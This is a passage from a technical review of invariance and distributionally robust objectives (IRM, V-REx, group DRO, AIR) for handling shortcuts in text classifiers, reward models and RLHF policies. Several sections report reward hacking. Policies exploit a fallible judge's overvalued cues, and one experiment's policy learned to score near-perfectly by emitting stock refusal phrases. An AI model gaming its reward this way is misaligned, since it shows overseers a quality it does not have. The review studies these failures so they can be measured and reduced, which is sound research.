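Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a text version of Colored MNIST. The classifier had to label sentences positive or negative, and the final punctuation mark replaced colour as the shortcut. A full stop went with positive labels and an exclamation mark with negative ones. The label noise and the shortcut's reliability matched the original, so the shortcut held in only 10% of test sentences.

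| Training method | 80% environment | 90% environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.2% | 81.8% | 30.4% |
| IRMv1 | 57.7% | 62.1% | 61.4% |
| ERM without the added marks | 58.7% | 65.8% | 61.5% |

IRMv1 did as well on the test sentences as a classifier that never saw the marks. But the classifier was a weak one that averaged word vectors and ignored word order. Such a model gets about 80% of clean labels right, so with a quarter of the labels flipped it can score only about 65%. Always guessing the more common label scores 52.2%. The test shows that IRMv1 can remove a shortcut based on a single token, but it provides little evidence about stronger models that use word order.

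Two of the study's experiments with coloured digits are relevant to preference data. In one, Choe and colleagues varied how much the reliability of colour differed between the two training environments. IRMv1 scored above chance once the difference reached five percentage points, and its score improved as the difference grew.

In the other, they varied the label noise, as if one pool of labellers were more careless than the other. This breaks IRM's condition, but IRMv1 still worked when the difference was small. It scored 70.4% when the two noise rates differed by five points, compared with 66.2% when they were equal. Its score fell to about 50% when they differed by ten points, which was also the difference in colour's reliability. With still larger differences, it relied on colour, as ERM did. Uneven label noise may therefore be acceptable in preference data as long as the shortcut's reliability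 varies more between sources than the noise does.

### Natural language inference

In natural language inference, the task in MultiNLI, a model decides how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) trained ELECTRA-Small, a small pretrained language model, on SNLI, a standard dataset for the task. It scored 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone, where guessing scores 33.3%. The hypothesis-only score shows that the data contains a strong shortcut, but it doesn't measure how heavily a model that sees both sentences relies on it. A reward model would be making a similar mistake if it scored a response without checking it against the prompt.

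*IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (Dranker, He and Belinkov, 2021) tested IRMv1 on this task in three increasingly realistic settings. The first used single letters in place of sentences, with an extra letter as the shortcut. When the extra letter always indicated the wrong label, ERM scored 0% and IRM scored 100%.

The second setting used SNLI and BERT. Dranker and colleagues put an artificial token in front of each hypothesis. The token matched the correct label in 70% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other. They then varied how often it matched in testing:

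| Training method | Token right in 80% | Token right in 33% | Token never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.5% | 85.2% | 79.2% |
| IRM | 92.3% | 87.2% | 83.5% |
| ERM without tokens | 90.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |

In the last column, the shortcut lowered ERM's accuracy by 9.8 points, and IRM recovered 4.3 of them. The shortcut hurt ERM far less here than in the punctuation test because the content of the sentences predicted the label better than the token did. BERT can label about 90% of SNLI examples correctly from content alone, while the token matched the label in only 80% of the training examples. In the punctuation test, the mark matched the label 85% of the time, and the flipped labels limited accuracy from content alone to 75%.

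The third setting used natural shortcuts, which a researcher can't add or remove at will, so Dranker and colleagues trained one classifier on the shortcut alone. For SNLI, this was BERT given only the hypothesis. For MultiNLI, it was a small network given only the degree of word overlap between the two sentences, because high overlap often occurs with the label "follows". They sorted the training examples by whether this classifier was confidently right, confidently wrong or unsure, and mixed them into two environments. The classifier was right on 70% of the examples it was confident about in one environment and 90% in the other.

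| Test examples | SNLI: ERM | SNLI: IRM | MultiNLI: ERM | MultiNLI: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut gives the right label | 97.4 | 91.4 | 96.7 | 95.4 |
| Shortcut gives no clear label | 84.5 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 83.8 |
| Shortcut gives the wrong label | 62.6 | 65.1 | 62.7 | 64.1 |

(The SNLI figures are accuracies. The MultiNLI figures are F1 scores averaged over two classes.)

IRM gained 2.5 points on the SNLI examples where the shortcut misleads and lost 6.0 where it helps. At those rates, IRM would be more accurate overall only if the shortcut misled in more than 71% of the examples where it points to a label. IRM's 1.5-point gain on MultiNLI is smaller than the standard deviation across its runs, which was 3.9. Annotators disagreed much more often about the SNLI examples where the shortcut misleads, so the highest achievable score there is probably lower, and some of the remaining errors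 may not be due to the objective.

The MultiNLI gain was also uneven. IRM did better than ERM on pairs where the hypothesis follows from the premise despite little word overlap, but slightly worse on pairs where it doesn't follow despite high overlap. Dranker and colleagues then tested both kinds of model on separately built challenge sets. IRM only matched ERM on a set with rewritten premises, and did worse on HANS, which is designed to detect models that rely on word overlap.

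The result depended on how many training examples contained the shortcut, how well the shortcut predicted the label, and how large the training set was. IRM tended to beat ERM when all three were high. With small training sets and natural shortcuts, ERM did better, and some IRM runs collapsed to near-chance accuracy. A developer would at least notice a collapse, because it also shows up on the training data. In preference data, length would be a common shortcut, since nearly every pair has a longer response, but flattery or unusual formatting might appear in only a small share of pairs.

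### Group DRO on MultiNLI

Sagawa and colleagues divided MultiNLI into six groups, one for each combination of the three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word such as "never". The smallest, in which the hypothesis contains a negation word and follows from the premise, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. Early stopping was essential to group DRO's success on this dataset. With each method at its own best settings, the results were:

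| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.8% | 66.4% |
| Sampling every group equally often | 81.2% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling had achieved most of group DRO's gain on photographs, but here it did worse than ERM. To make the smallest group a sixth of the training samples, equal sampling must repeat each of that group's examples about 23 times as often as ordinary training does. Sagawa and colleagues concluded that this overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO, by contrast, can stop giving a group extra weight once the loss on that group has fallen.

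They also showed why a fixed set of weights may not be able to replace group DRO. If the losses are convex, some set of weights always leads to the group DRO solution, but there may be no such set for non-convex losses, including those of neural networks. In their illustration with two data points, the group DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every weighted average of the two losses is minimized at a point where the worst-case loss is 1.0.

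It is less certain whether the 11-point gain came from removing a shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues describe negation words as strongly correlated with contradiction, but *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports no obvious spurious correlation in MultiNLI, only very unequal groups. In either case, group DRO improved performance on the group where ERM did poorly.

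### Comments, reviews and code

*WILDS* (2020), the paper that introduced the benchmark collection of that name, tested IRM, group DRO and CORAL on ten datasets. CORAL is a feature-matching method that penalizes differences between domains in the means and covariances of a model's features. Three of the datasets contain text or code:

| Dataset and measure | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
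| CivilComments, worst group | 56.0% | 65.6% | 66.3% | 70.0% |
| Amazon reviews, reviewer at the 10th percentile | 53.8% | 52.9% | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| Code completion, class and method names | 67.9% | 65.9% | 64.3% | 65.9% |

The task in CivilComments is to detect toxic comments on online articles. Classifiers tend to treat the mention of some demographic groups as a sign of toxicity. The benchmark measures accuracy separately on toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities, such as Muslim or female, and reports the lowest of the sixteen results. ERM averaged 92.2% over all comments, but its accuracy on the worst group was 36 points lower. Group DRO narrowed this gap by 14 points.

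*WILDS* attributes the gains from IRM and CORAL to their code sampling the minority domain more often, not to the invariance penalty. IRM's gain of ten points would otherwise look like the best result for such a penalty on natural text.

Later methods have barely improved on group DRO's score. The best result in *UNMASK* (2026), a study of how to find shortcuts in text automatically, was about 72%. It came from retraining only the last layer, and it was the same for BERT and for RoBERTa. On natural language inference, retraining the last layer was no better than ERM. (Some papers report CivilComments scores that can't be compared with these. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), for example, puts all the identities together, which leaves four groups.)

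Simple statistics may not find the identities that group DRO needs as labels. In *UNMASK*, the ten words most strongly associated with a CivilComments label were all insults, which are a legitimate sign of toxicity, and none referred to any of the eight identities. The paper's own method, which doesn't use the identity labels, found six of them. A search for cues that predict human preference would face the same difficulty, because a high correlation doesn't show whether people were judging the cue itself or something that went with it.

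In the Amazon reviews dataset, the model predicts a review's star rating from its text. The training set has 5,008 reviewers, and the test set has different ones. ERM's average accuracy was 71.9%, but its accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile was only 53.8%, and none of the three methods improved on the 10th-percentile figure. Of these tests, this one is the closest to a change of raters. However, an invariance objective has little information to use here, because the text may not show that a new reviewer tends to give four stars for "works perfectly." In the code dataset, the environments are more than 5,300 software repositories, and all three methods did worse than ERM. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, since the settings were chosen using a separate validation set with a similar shift.

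### Invariant language modelling

In *Invariant Language Modeling*, Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021) applied the game version of IRM to the language model itself. They further trained two small pretrained models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, to fill in missing words. Each batch came from one environment, in turn, and updated the shared body and that environment's own output head.

The first experiment trained models on two environments, clean Wikipedia articles and the full HTML of Wikipedia pages, and tested them on clean text. DistilBERT's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 4.71 with ordinary training and 4.43 with the invariant method. RoBERTa's was 3.93 with ordinary training and 3.66 with the invariant method. These gains are small compared with the effect of further training itself, which lowered DistilBERT's perplexity from 14.43 to 4.71 even without the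 invariant method.

The second experiment is more relevant to shortcuts. Peyrard and colleagues split a text collection into two parts and swapped the gendered words in one of them, so that "he" became "she". They measured how strongly each model preferred one gender when the sentence gave no clue. Ordinary training removed the preference only when the two parts were about equal in size. The invariant method did as well when the swapped part was a tenth the size of the unchanged part. If that carried over to reward models, a developer would need only a modest number of comparisons in which the usual cue favors the worse response. But the method alternates between the two parts, so the smaller one supplies half of the batches however little data it has. Some of the benefit may therefore come from balanced sampling, as it did for IRM on CivilComments.

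The third experiment used natural environments: 11 domains from the Pile, a large and varied text collection, with another nine held out for testing. For DistilBERT, the results were:

| Training method | Perplexity, training domains | Perplexity, new domains | Average on GLUE tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.0 | 31.5 | 72.1 |
| Averaged heads, all updated together | 22.3 | 32.8 | 72.3 |
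| Invariant method | 20.3 | 30.3 | 72.5 |

The invariant method improved perplexity (lower is better) more on the training domains than on new ones. If it worked mainly by giving up domain-specific cues, one would expect the opposite. Averaging several heads, without any competition between environments, produced most of the improvement on the training domains but made the model worse on new ones. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the invariant method gained only 0.3 points. Peyrard and colleagues suggest that the Pile's domains were the wrong environments for those tasks, but leave open how to choose better ones.

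### Larger and better-pretrained models

Pretraining helps a model grasp content, which should make it rely less on shortcuts. BERT scored 79% with a token that always misled, while the bag-of-words classifier scored 30% with reversed punctuation, which seems to fit this. But the two tests also differed in how well the shortcut predicted the label, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining. On CivilComments, RoBERTa did no better than BERT after last-layer retraining, despite having had more pretraining.

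The evidence on recent large models is thinner, and it doesn't suggest that making models larger solves the problem. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples were spurious. On one instruction-following task with DPO, raising the share from 10% to 90% lowered the largest model's accuracy by 4.2 points, from 42.4% to 38.2%, and the smallest model's by 1.6 points, from 37.4% to 35.8%. With two other training methods, the smallest model scored highest at the 90% level.

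Wang and colleagues measured consistency by making the same request in several forms, such as a multiple-choice question and a role-play. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a leading model in late 2025, handled 85.1% of the safety prompts in their harder test set correctly, but handled every form of a request correctly in only 26.5% of cases. Independent errors would explain part of this difference. If each request had eight forms, independent errors at that rate would leave 27% of requests fully correct. Still, the model's responses depended on the form of a request as well as its content.

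They also added V-REx to the reinforcement learning of Qwen-2.5-14B, with the forms of the prompt as environments. This trains a policy and not a reward model, but it is a direct test of V-REx on a large language model:

| Training method | Safety, familiar forms | Safety, new forms | Maths, familiar forms | Maths, new forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (GRPO) | 96.9% | 73.0% | 93.8% | 82.3% |
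| With V-REx | 82.2% | 62.3% | 93.0% | 83.2% |
| With a one-sided penalty | 98.5% | 88.2% | 93.6% | 88.5% |

V-REx lowered safety accuracy by more than ten points on both familiar and new forms, and barely changed accuracy in maths. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the rewards. Most maths answers can be checked automatically, whereas another language model had to judge the open-ended safety responses. In safety, the variance penalty could therefore lower performance on the questions with checkable answers. Their one-sided penalty, which protects those questions, improved safety accuracy on new forms by 15 points.

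### Which conditions went with gains?

IRM's largest gain on text, 31 points, came when the shortcut predicted the training labels better than the content did. When the content was more predictive, ERM already relied on it for most decisions, and IRM added a few points at most. Group DRO's gains came when the data had labels for the relevant attribute and ERM performed poorly on a small group. None of the methods helped when the environments were reviewers or repositories and no known shortcut reversed between them.

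Preference data shares features with both the cases where IRM succeeded and those where it failed. People often disagree about which response is better, so quality predicts preference labels less reliably than content predicts SNLI labels, and a cue such as length is more likely to dominate, as punctuation did. But preference datasets are usually small, and IRM did worse than ERM when the shortcuts were natural and there was little data.

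## What happened when robust objectives were tried on preference data?

A developer can use a robust objective in RLHF to train the reward model, which changes the scores, or to train the policy, which changes how the policy responds to fixed scores. Only training the reward model this way directly tests whether the objective makes a reward model more robust, but almost all the published experiments train the policy. A limited literature search in December 2026 found no study that trains a reward model with IRM, V-REx or group DRO, though one may exist. The closest study trained reward models with DRO over a ball of distributions and found little or no benefit. The results for policies range from clear gains to serious damage.

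Recent work still focuses on the policy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), for example, leaves its reward models unchanged. In one version of the method, each training step selects one of the policy's sampled responses and corrects its score.

### A reward model trained for the worst case

In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) trained reward models on 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a collection of public preference datasets. They minimized the Bradley–Terry loss on whichever distribution made it highest within a total variation distance ρ of the training data. Total variation is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

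Their algorithm finds the worst case separately for each batch. Under total variation, the worst case moves a share ρ of the total weight from the pairs with the lowest losses to the pair with the highest loss. In a batch of 16 pairs, each pair normally has 6.25% of the weight. At ρ = 0.2, the highest-loss pair has about 26%, and the three lowest-loss pairs have none. The highest-loss pair's share rises to 46% at ρ = 0.4 and 100% at ρ = 1.

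In the RewardBench results below, the Gemma-2B figures are averages over five runs with standard errors, and the Mistral-7B figures have no error bars.

| Training | Gemma-2B, average | Gemma-2B, Chat-Hard | Gemma-2B, Reasoning | Mistral-7B, average | Mistral-7B, Chat-Hard | Mistral-7B, Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.3 ± 0.4 | 45.0 ± 0.4 | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 71.5 |
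| ρ = 0.1 | 72.7 ± 0.1 | 44.3 ± 0.4 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 77.6 | 59.4 | 66.0 |
| ρ = 0.2 | 72.9 ± 0.5 | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 78.8 | 56.1 | 74.6 |
| ρ = 0.4 | 61.0 ± 4.0 | 33.5 ± 3.7 | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 69.1 | 46.3 | 56.0 |
| ρ = 1.0 | 46.4 ± 8.7 | 32.3 ± 7.5 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 66.4 | 46.1 | 59.9 |

Gemma-2B's best average with robust training is 0.6 points above standard training, which is about one combined standard error. For Mistral-7B, standard training did better than robust training at every radius. At ρ = 0.2, Gemma-2B gained 4.6 points in reasoning, about twice the combined standard error, and lost 2.5 points in Chat-Hard, more than three times the combined standard error. The loss in Chat-Hard is therefore statistically clearer than the gain in reasoning, although Mandal and colleagues emphasize the gain.

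Chat-Hard is also the section most relevant to shortcuts. Four of its six subsets are adversarial, pairing a response that follows the instruction with one that doesn't but looks better on the surface. In a single run, standard Gemma-2B scored between 22% and 47% on these four subsets, all below chance, and training with ρ = 0.2 didn't improve its score on any of them. Mistral-7B lost 7 to 11 points on each.

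Most of the reasoning gain comes from the maths pairs. In a single run with Gemma-2B at ρ = 0.2, accuracy on these pairs rose from 47.7% to 61.7%, while average accuracy on the six programming languages rose by only about one point. RewardBench weights maths and code equally, so the maths pairs account for roughly nine-tenths of the gain. The reWordBench study found that the answer format alone identifies the correct solution in these pairs. A reward model could therefore gain 14 points by favouring a different format, without judging the mathematics any better. With Mistral-7B, accuracy on the same pairs went from 51.0% to 39.8% at ρ = 0.1, 57.9% at 0.2 and 43.4% at 0.8. This variation looks more like an unstable format preference than an ability to judge mathematics.

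The paper's largest quoted improvement, 23.4 points on the maths pairs, comes from a single run at a radius of ρ = 0.4. That run averaged 74.6% overall, but the mean of five runs at the same radius was 61.0%, so training at this radius evidently succeeds in some runs and collapses in others.

Mandal and colleagues also removed one data source at a time from the training set, and the results in the appendix happen to show how much scores vary by chance. Without Anthropic's preference data, they trained two standard Gemma-2B reward models, one as the baseline for total variation and one as the baseline for another distance, χ². The two models should differ only by chance. They scored 73.6% and 73.0% on RewardBench, and 75.8% and 73.6% on MT Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. The RewardBench gap is as large as the gain from robust training in the main experiment.

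Label noise helps to explain the weak results. Once a reward model is reasonably accurate, the pair with the highest loss in a batch is often one that the labeller got wrong or that people disagree about, and the objective gives that pair the most weight. Mandal and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges for linear reward models, but the proof requires batches whose size grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. The proof also concerns the worst-case loss on the labels as given, so convergence doesn't protect against bad labels.

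The other is that the ball is too small to cover the shift. In the length example, deployment is at a total variation distance of 0.75 from the training data, and reward models in this study already collapsed at 0.4. A ball of radius 0.75 would also share the flaw of the relative-entropy ball, because it would include a world in which labellers always prefer the worse response.

### Robust versions of DPO

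DPO's loss is the Bradley–Terry loss applied to an implicit reward, which is proportional to a response's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the starting model. Robust DPO is therefore closer to robust reward modelling than robust PPO is, even though it produces a policy.

Mandal and colleagues applied the same total-variation objective to DPO, with better results than for reward models:

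| Training | Gemma-2B: familiar data | HHH Alignment | MT Bench | Mistral-7B: familiar data | HHH Alignment | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 | 69.5 | 75.5 | 67.7 |
| ρ = 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 | 71.5 | 80.6 | 72.1 |
| ρ = 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 | 73.1 |
| ρ = 1.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |

(HHH Alignment tests whether a model prefers helpful, honest and harmless answers.)

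Mistral-7B gained four or five points on both unfamiliar tests. But accuracy on familiar data also rose, and for Gemma-2B at ρ = 0.8 it rose more than on either unfamiliar test. A worst-case objective normally lowers accuracy somewhat on data like the training set. The improvement suggests that concentrating on hard pairs made DPO training more effective in general, so not all of the gains on unfamiliar data are evidence of robustness to shift.

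Their PPO experiments are less informative. Each robust run combined a robust reward model with a robust policy objective at the same radius, so their effects can't be separated. With Gemma-2B, the best setting raised accuracy on MT Bench from 59.9% to 61.6%, with a standard error of 1.0, and left accuracy on familiar data unchanged. With Mistral-7B, the best gains were large, but the standard policy had probably failed to train properly, since it scored only 31% to 42%, worse than guessing between two responses.

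Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, use named groups instead of a ball. They start with group DRO for a reward model, minimizing the largest Bradley–Terry loss of any group, and then substitute DPO's implicit reward. They also prove that applying the worst case over groups to the policy step, with an ordinary reward model, leads to the same loss. Of these studies, this one comes closest mathematically to training a reward model with group DRO.

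The training procedure also uses group DRO's running weights, but scales the losses by the inverse of group size so that small groups aren't undertrained. When only a policy's final linear layer changes, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps.

In a synthetic test with 300 comparisons and two groups, Ramesh and colleagues compared this procedure with ordinary DPO and with fixed weights that correct only for group size. When the groups differed only in size, the fixed weights recovered much of the benefit. When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, the fixed weights had no effect because there was no size imbalance to correct, while the adaptive weights still lowered the worst group's loss. Group DRO had a similar advantage over equal sampling on MultiNLI.

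The test on real opinions used Gemma-2B and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. For each question, the preferred response was the country's most popular answer, and the rejected response was another answer picked at random. The robust method improved loss and accuracy for the worst-off country and narrowed the gaps between countries. It put more weight on the second and fifth groups, which are Egypt and Japan if the numbering follows the paper's order of countries. Neither has the least data (Japan has the most), so the extra weight reflected difficulty rather than a shortage of examples.

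These results concern fairness more than deployment shift. Training and testing covered the same five countries, and every prompt named the country, so the policy could learn a separate standard for each. An invariant model would ignore the country. The experiment doesn't show how the policy would perform on a sixth country. Ramesh and colleagues also acknowledge that their method offers no significant advantage when groups are balanced and about equally difficult.

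Two earlier attempts at robustness involved reward models. In 2022, Anthropic researchers weighted helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons differently when training a reward model, but they chose the weights themselves rather than using a worst-case objective. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) learns a separate reward model for each sub-population and then trains one policy to satisfy the worst-off one, so the robustness comes from the policy rather than the reward models.

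### A variance penalty that helped a policy

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, brought something very like V-REx into PPO. They trained the reward model in the ordinary way and changed only the policy's objective:

maximize (average return) − β · (variance of return across groups).

PPO already uses a second network, the critic, to predict a response's return, which is the reward it accumulates. Zheng and colleagues added a classifier to the critic. The classifier sorts responses into two groups without group labels and learns to make the groups' returns as different as possible, while the policy learns to make them similar. In practice, the classifier separated prompts on which reward rose quickly from those on which it rose slowly.

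The method also adjusts the KL penalty that PPO usually includes to keep the policy close to its starting point. Zheng and colleagues made this penalty stronger for responses that probably belonged to the high-return group and weaker for the rest, which gives the policy more freedom to change where it's doing badly.

They trained Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and used GPT-4 to compare its responses with those from another policy. Plain PPO is a poor baseline because, without a KL penalty, it became unstable on the dialogue data and tended to produce meaningless text. PPO with an ordinary KL penalty is a fairer baseline. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses against it, and the rest are ties.

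| Method | Harmful prompts | Helpfulness prompts | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, β = 0.01 | 40.4 – 25.9 | 29.5 – 6.7 | 34.1 – 17.7 |
| Variance penalty only | 35.2 – 28.5 | 24.6 – 9.2 | 31.3 – 22.9 |
| Adaptive KL penalty only | 31.1 – 30.1 | 23.4 – 19.5 | 29.3 – 24.4 |
| Group DRO | 31.0 – 21.7 | 20.9 – 13.6 | 25.9 – 22.8 |
| Just Train Twice (JTT) | 32.1 – 20.1 | 23.4 – 10.6 | 27.9 – 23.2 |
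| Full method, β = 0.05 | 34.4 – 24.4 | 27.1 – 8.6 | 28.9 – 30.8 |
| Full method, β = 0.1 | 37.0 – 25.6 | 27.0 – 7.4 | 29.9 – 28.8 |
| Full method, β = 1 | 27.4 – 36.9 | 21.6 – 11.2 | 23.7 – 33.3 |

Human judges agreed closely with GPT-4, preferring the full method by 38.7% to 25.8% on harmful prompts and 37.1% to 20.2% on summaries. The variance penalty accounted for more of the gain than the adaptive KL penalty. The full method did better than DPO on helpfulness and summaries but tied with it on harmful prompts.

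Group DRO and JTT, which normally retrains a model with extra weight on the examples it found hardest, also beat PPO on all three tasks. Both used the groups that the classifier had inferred. The full method's lead over them is less certain than the table suggests, because it isn't clear whether they also had the adaptive KL penalty. Without that component, the variance penalty's winning margin on harmful prompts is 6.7 points, compared with 9.3 for group DRO and 12.0 for JTT. (A fifth method, based on the plain average of the groups' returns, lost to PPO everywhere. But its objective, as printed, subtracts that average from the quantity being maximized, so it's a poor test of simply balancing the groups.)

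The result depends heavily on β: a small penalty helped, while larger ones helped less or did harm. The best of the four values tried was 0.01, the smallest. At 0.05 the policy was already losing slightly to PPO on summaries, and at 1 it lost on two of the three tasks. Zheng and colleagues tried no value between 0.1 and 1, so the point where the failure starts is unknown.

On prompts from other sources, the gains mostly held or grew. Zheng and colleagues tested harmful questions from another safety dataset, and news articles instead of Reddit posts. In summarization, the share of losses to plain PPO fell from 32.2% to 12.8%. This is evidence that the policy coped better with unfamiliar prompts. The paper's significance tests add little to it, since they only check whether wins, ties and losses each occur a third of the time. Two equally good policies could produce a significant result by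 tying on most prompts.

One plausible reason that equalizing returns could help despite a flawed reward model is that the score may climb fastest on prompts where the policy has found something that the reward model overvalues. A penalty on the gap between groups slows the climb on those prompts and shifts effort to others, much as a KL penalty does. If this explanation is right, the method limits the damage from the reward model's shortcuts but doesn't remove them.

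### A variance penalty that damaged a policy

Wang and colleagues got the opposite result in the V-REx experiment described earlier, which used checkable and open-ended forms of the same request as environments. A frozen copy of Qwen-2.5-14B scored the open-ended responses on safety and moral questions.

V-REx's drop in safety accuracy looks worse when measured by group accuracy, the share of requests that the policy handles correctly in every form. Anchor invariance regularization (AIR) is the study's one-sided penalty.

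| Training method | Safety, familiar | Safety, new | Moral, familiar | Moral, new | Maths, familiar | Maths, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (GRPO) | 71.2% | 13.7% | 34.3% | 14.7% | 64.6% | 40.7% |
| With V-REx | 35.4% | 8.8% | 7.2% | 3.7% | 60.7% | 42.5% |
| With AIR | 84.6% | 60.8% | 59.9% | 47.8% | 63.7% | 61.1% |

With a second reinforcement-learning algorithm, GSPO, V-REx cut group accuracy on familiar safety prompts from 70.2% to 33.2%, and AIR raised it to 98.1%.

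V-REx's fall on new safety prompts, from 13.7% to 8.8%, is weaker evidence than its fall on familiar ones. The percentages for new prompts fit a test set of 102 requests, so the fall is from 14 correct requests to 9, and AIR's 60.8% would be 62 correct. On familiar safety prompts, every other method's percentages fit a test set of 104 requests, but V-REx's 35.4% and 33.2% don't correspond to whole numbers of requests. They may be averages over several runs or come from a slightly different test set. The drop on familiar prompts is too large for either to explain, but the exact figures deserve some caution.

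### Why a symmetric penalty can worsen the reliable context

Take two contexts and let R_a and R_o be the average risk, meaning minus the reward, in the reliable context (the anchor) and the open-ended one. The variance of two numbers is a quarter of their squared difference, so the V-REx objective is

½(R_a + R_o) + (λ/4)·(R_a − R_o)².

Suppose the anchor is doing better, by a gap g = R_o − R_a > 0. Differentiating and collecting terms gives

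gradient = ½(1 − λg)·∇R_a + ½(1 + λg)·∇R_o.

Once g exceeds 1/λ, the threshold given earlier for V-REx, the anchor's weight is negative and gradient descent pushes up its risk. For example, suppose λ is 1 and the average reward is 3 in the anchor and 1 in the open-ended context. The objective is −2 + 1 = −1. If the anchor's reward falls to 2 and nothing else changes, the objective improves to −1.5 + 0.25 = −1.25, even though the policy has only got worse.

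Wang and colleagues prove that such a step exists whenever g is above 1/λ, the anchor's gradient isn't zero, and the two gradients don't lie along the same line. The step is the part of the anchor's gradient that is perpendicular to the open-ended gradient. To a first approximation, moving along it raises the anchor's risk without changing the open-ended context's risk.

AIR uses a different penalty:

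½(R_a + R_o) + λ·(R_o − sg[R_a])².

The stop-gradient, sg, leaves the value of R_a unchanged but makes the optimizer treat it as a constant. The gradient becomes

½·∇R_a + (½ + 2λg)·∇R_o.

The anchor's weight is now ½, regardless of the gap. Lowering the anchor's reward would still reduce the penalty's value, but the gradient has no term that pushes the optimizer to do this. The gap affects only how strongly training acts on the open-ended context. Training on that context can still affect the anchor indirectly, since both depend on the same network.

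AIR can also lower open-ended rewards. If they are higher than the anchor's, g is negative, and a large enough gap makes the open-ended weight negative, so training pushes those rewards down. This is deliberate, because a policy that gets high scores from a fallible judge but mediocre scores on checkable questions is probably exploiting the judge. Lowering the rewards would be a mistake if the policy really were better at open-ended prompts.

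Wang and colleagues tested this with a deliberately bad reward. For open-ended safety prompts, they replaced the judge with a rule that gave full marks for stock refusal phrases such as "I am sorry", while the checkable prompts kept their proper rewards. With standard training, the policy soon scored almost perfectly under the rule but badly under a stricter judge. A policy trained with AIR also scored highly under the rule, but it did much better than the standard one under the stricter judge. A small amount of trustworthy feedback can thus make up for a bad reward elsewhere, at least when both kinds of prompt test the same behaviour.

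### Was V-REx given a fair trial?

The derivation shows how V-REx could have caused the damage, but not whether it did. That depends on λ, V-REx's penalty weight, and Wang and colleagues don't report its value or how they chose it. They did tune AIR's weight, which worked best between 0.0008 and 0.001.

The size of the rewards gives a rough check. A safety response earns between −1 and 2.5 for content, plus 1.25 for following the required format or −1 for breaking it. Total rewards therefore run from −2 to 3.75, and the gap between two contexts can't exceed 5.75. For the anchor's weight to turn negative, λ has to be above 1/5.75, or about 0.17. That is more than 200 times the weight they used for AIR. If V-REx had the same weight as AIR, the anchor's weight could never have turned negative, and the drop needs another explanation. If V-REx had a much larger weight, a smaller one might have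 done less harm. (GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt before updating the policy, so the true threshold could be somewhat different.)

Different reward scales are another possible cause. On open-ended safety prompts, a plain refusal earns 1.25 for content and a friendly one earns 2.5. A policy that refuses every harmful request can therefore earn quite different average rewards in two contexts because only one has a bonus for friendliness. V-REx would treat this difference as a failure of invariance.

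### Why the two results differ

The two studies applied nearly the same penalty to similar kinds of policies, but one reported that it helped and the other reported severe damage. At least three differences between them could explain the conflicting results.

One possible explanation is that some rewards were less reliable than others. Wang and colleagues blame this for the damage, and it would also explain why V-REx did so little harm in maths. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, a single learned reward model scored everything. Neither group's reward was more trustworthy than the other's, so lowering the higher reward may have reduced real quality only slightly.

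Penalty size is an equally plausible explanation. The 1/λ threshold applies to both studies. Zheng and colleagues clip each reward to between −5 and 5, so the gap between two groups can't exceed 10. At β = 0.01 the sign would flip only at a gap of 100, but at β = 1 a gap of 1 is enough. This matches their gains at the smallest weight and losses at the largest. The comparison is rough because their returns add up over the words of a response and may be larger than a single reward. V-REx's weight in the other study could be anywhere on this scale.

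These two explanations are hard to separate because less reliable contexts also tend to have larger gaps, and a larger gap makes a given penalty more likely to do harm. Varying V-REx's penalty weight on the mixed safety prompts would help. If a small weight gave modest gains, the problem would be mostly tuning, but if every weight did harm, reliability would be the better explanation.

The measures also differ. Zheng and colleagues report win rates over all prompts, which can rise even if the policy gets worse on the group that was doing well. Group accuracy instead magnifies small declines. With eight forms per request and independent errors, a fall in ordinary accuracy from 95% to 85% would cut group accuracy from 66% to 27%. The difference in measures can't explain the whole disagreement, because V-REx also lowered ordinary accuracy on safety prompts.

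### What this implies for training a reward model

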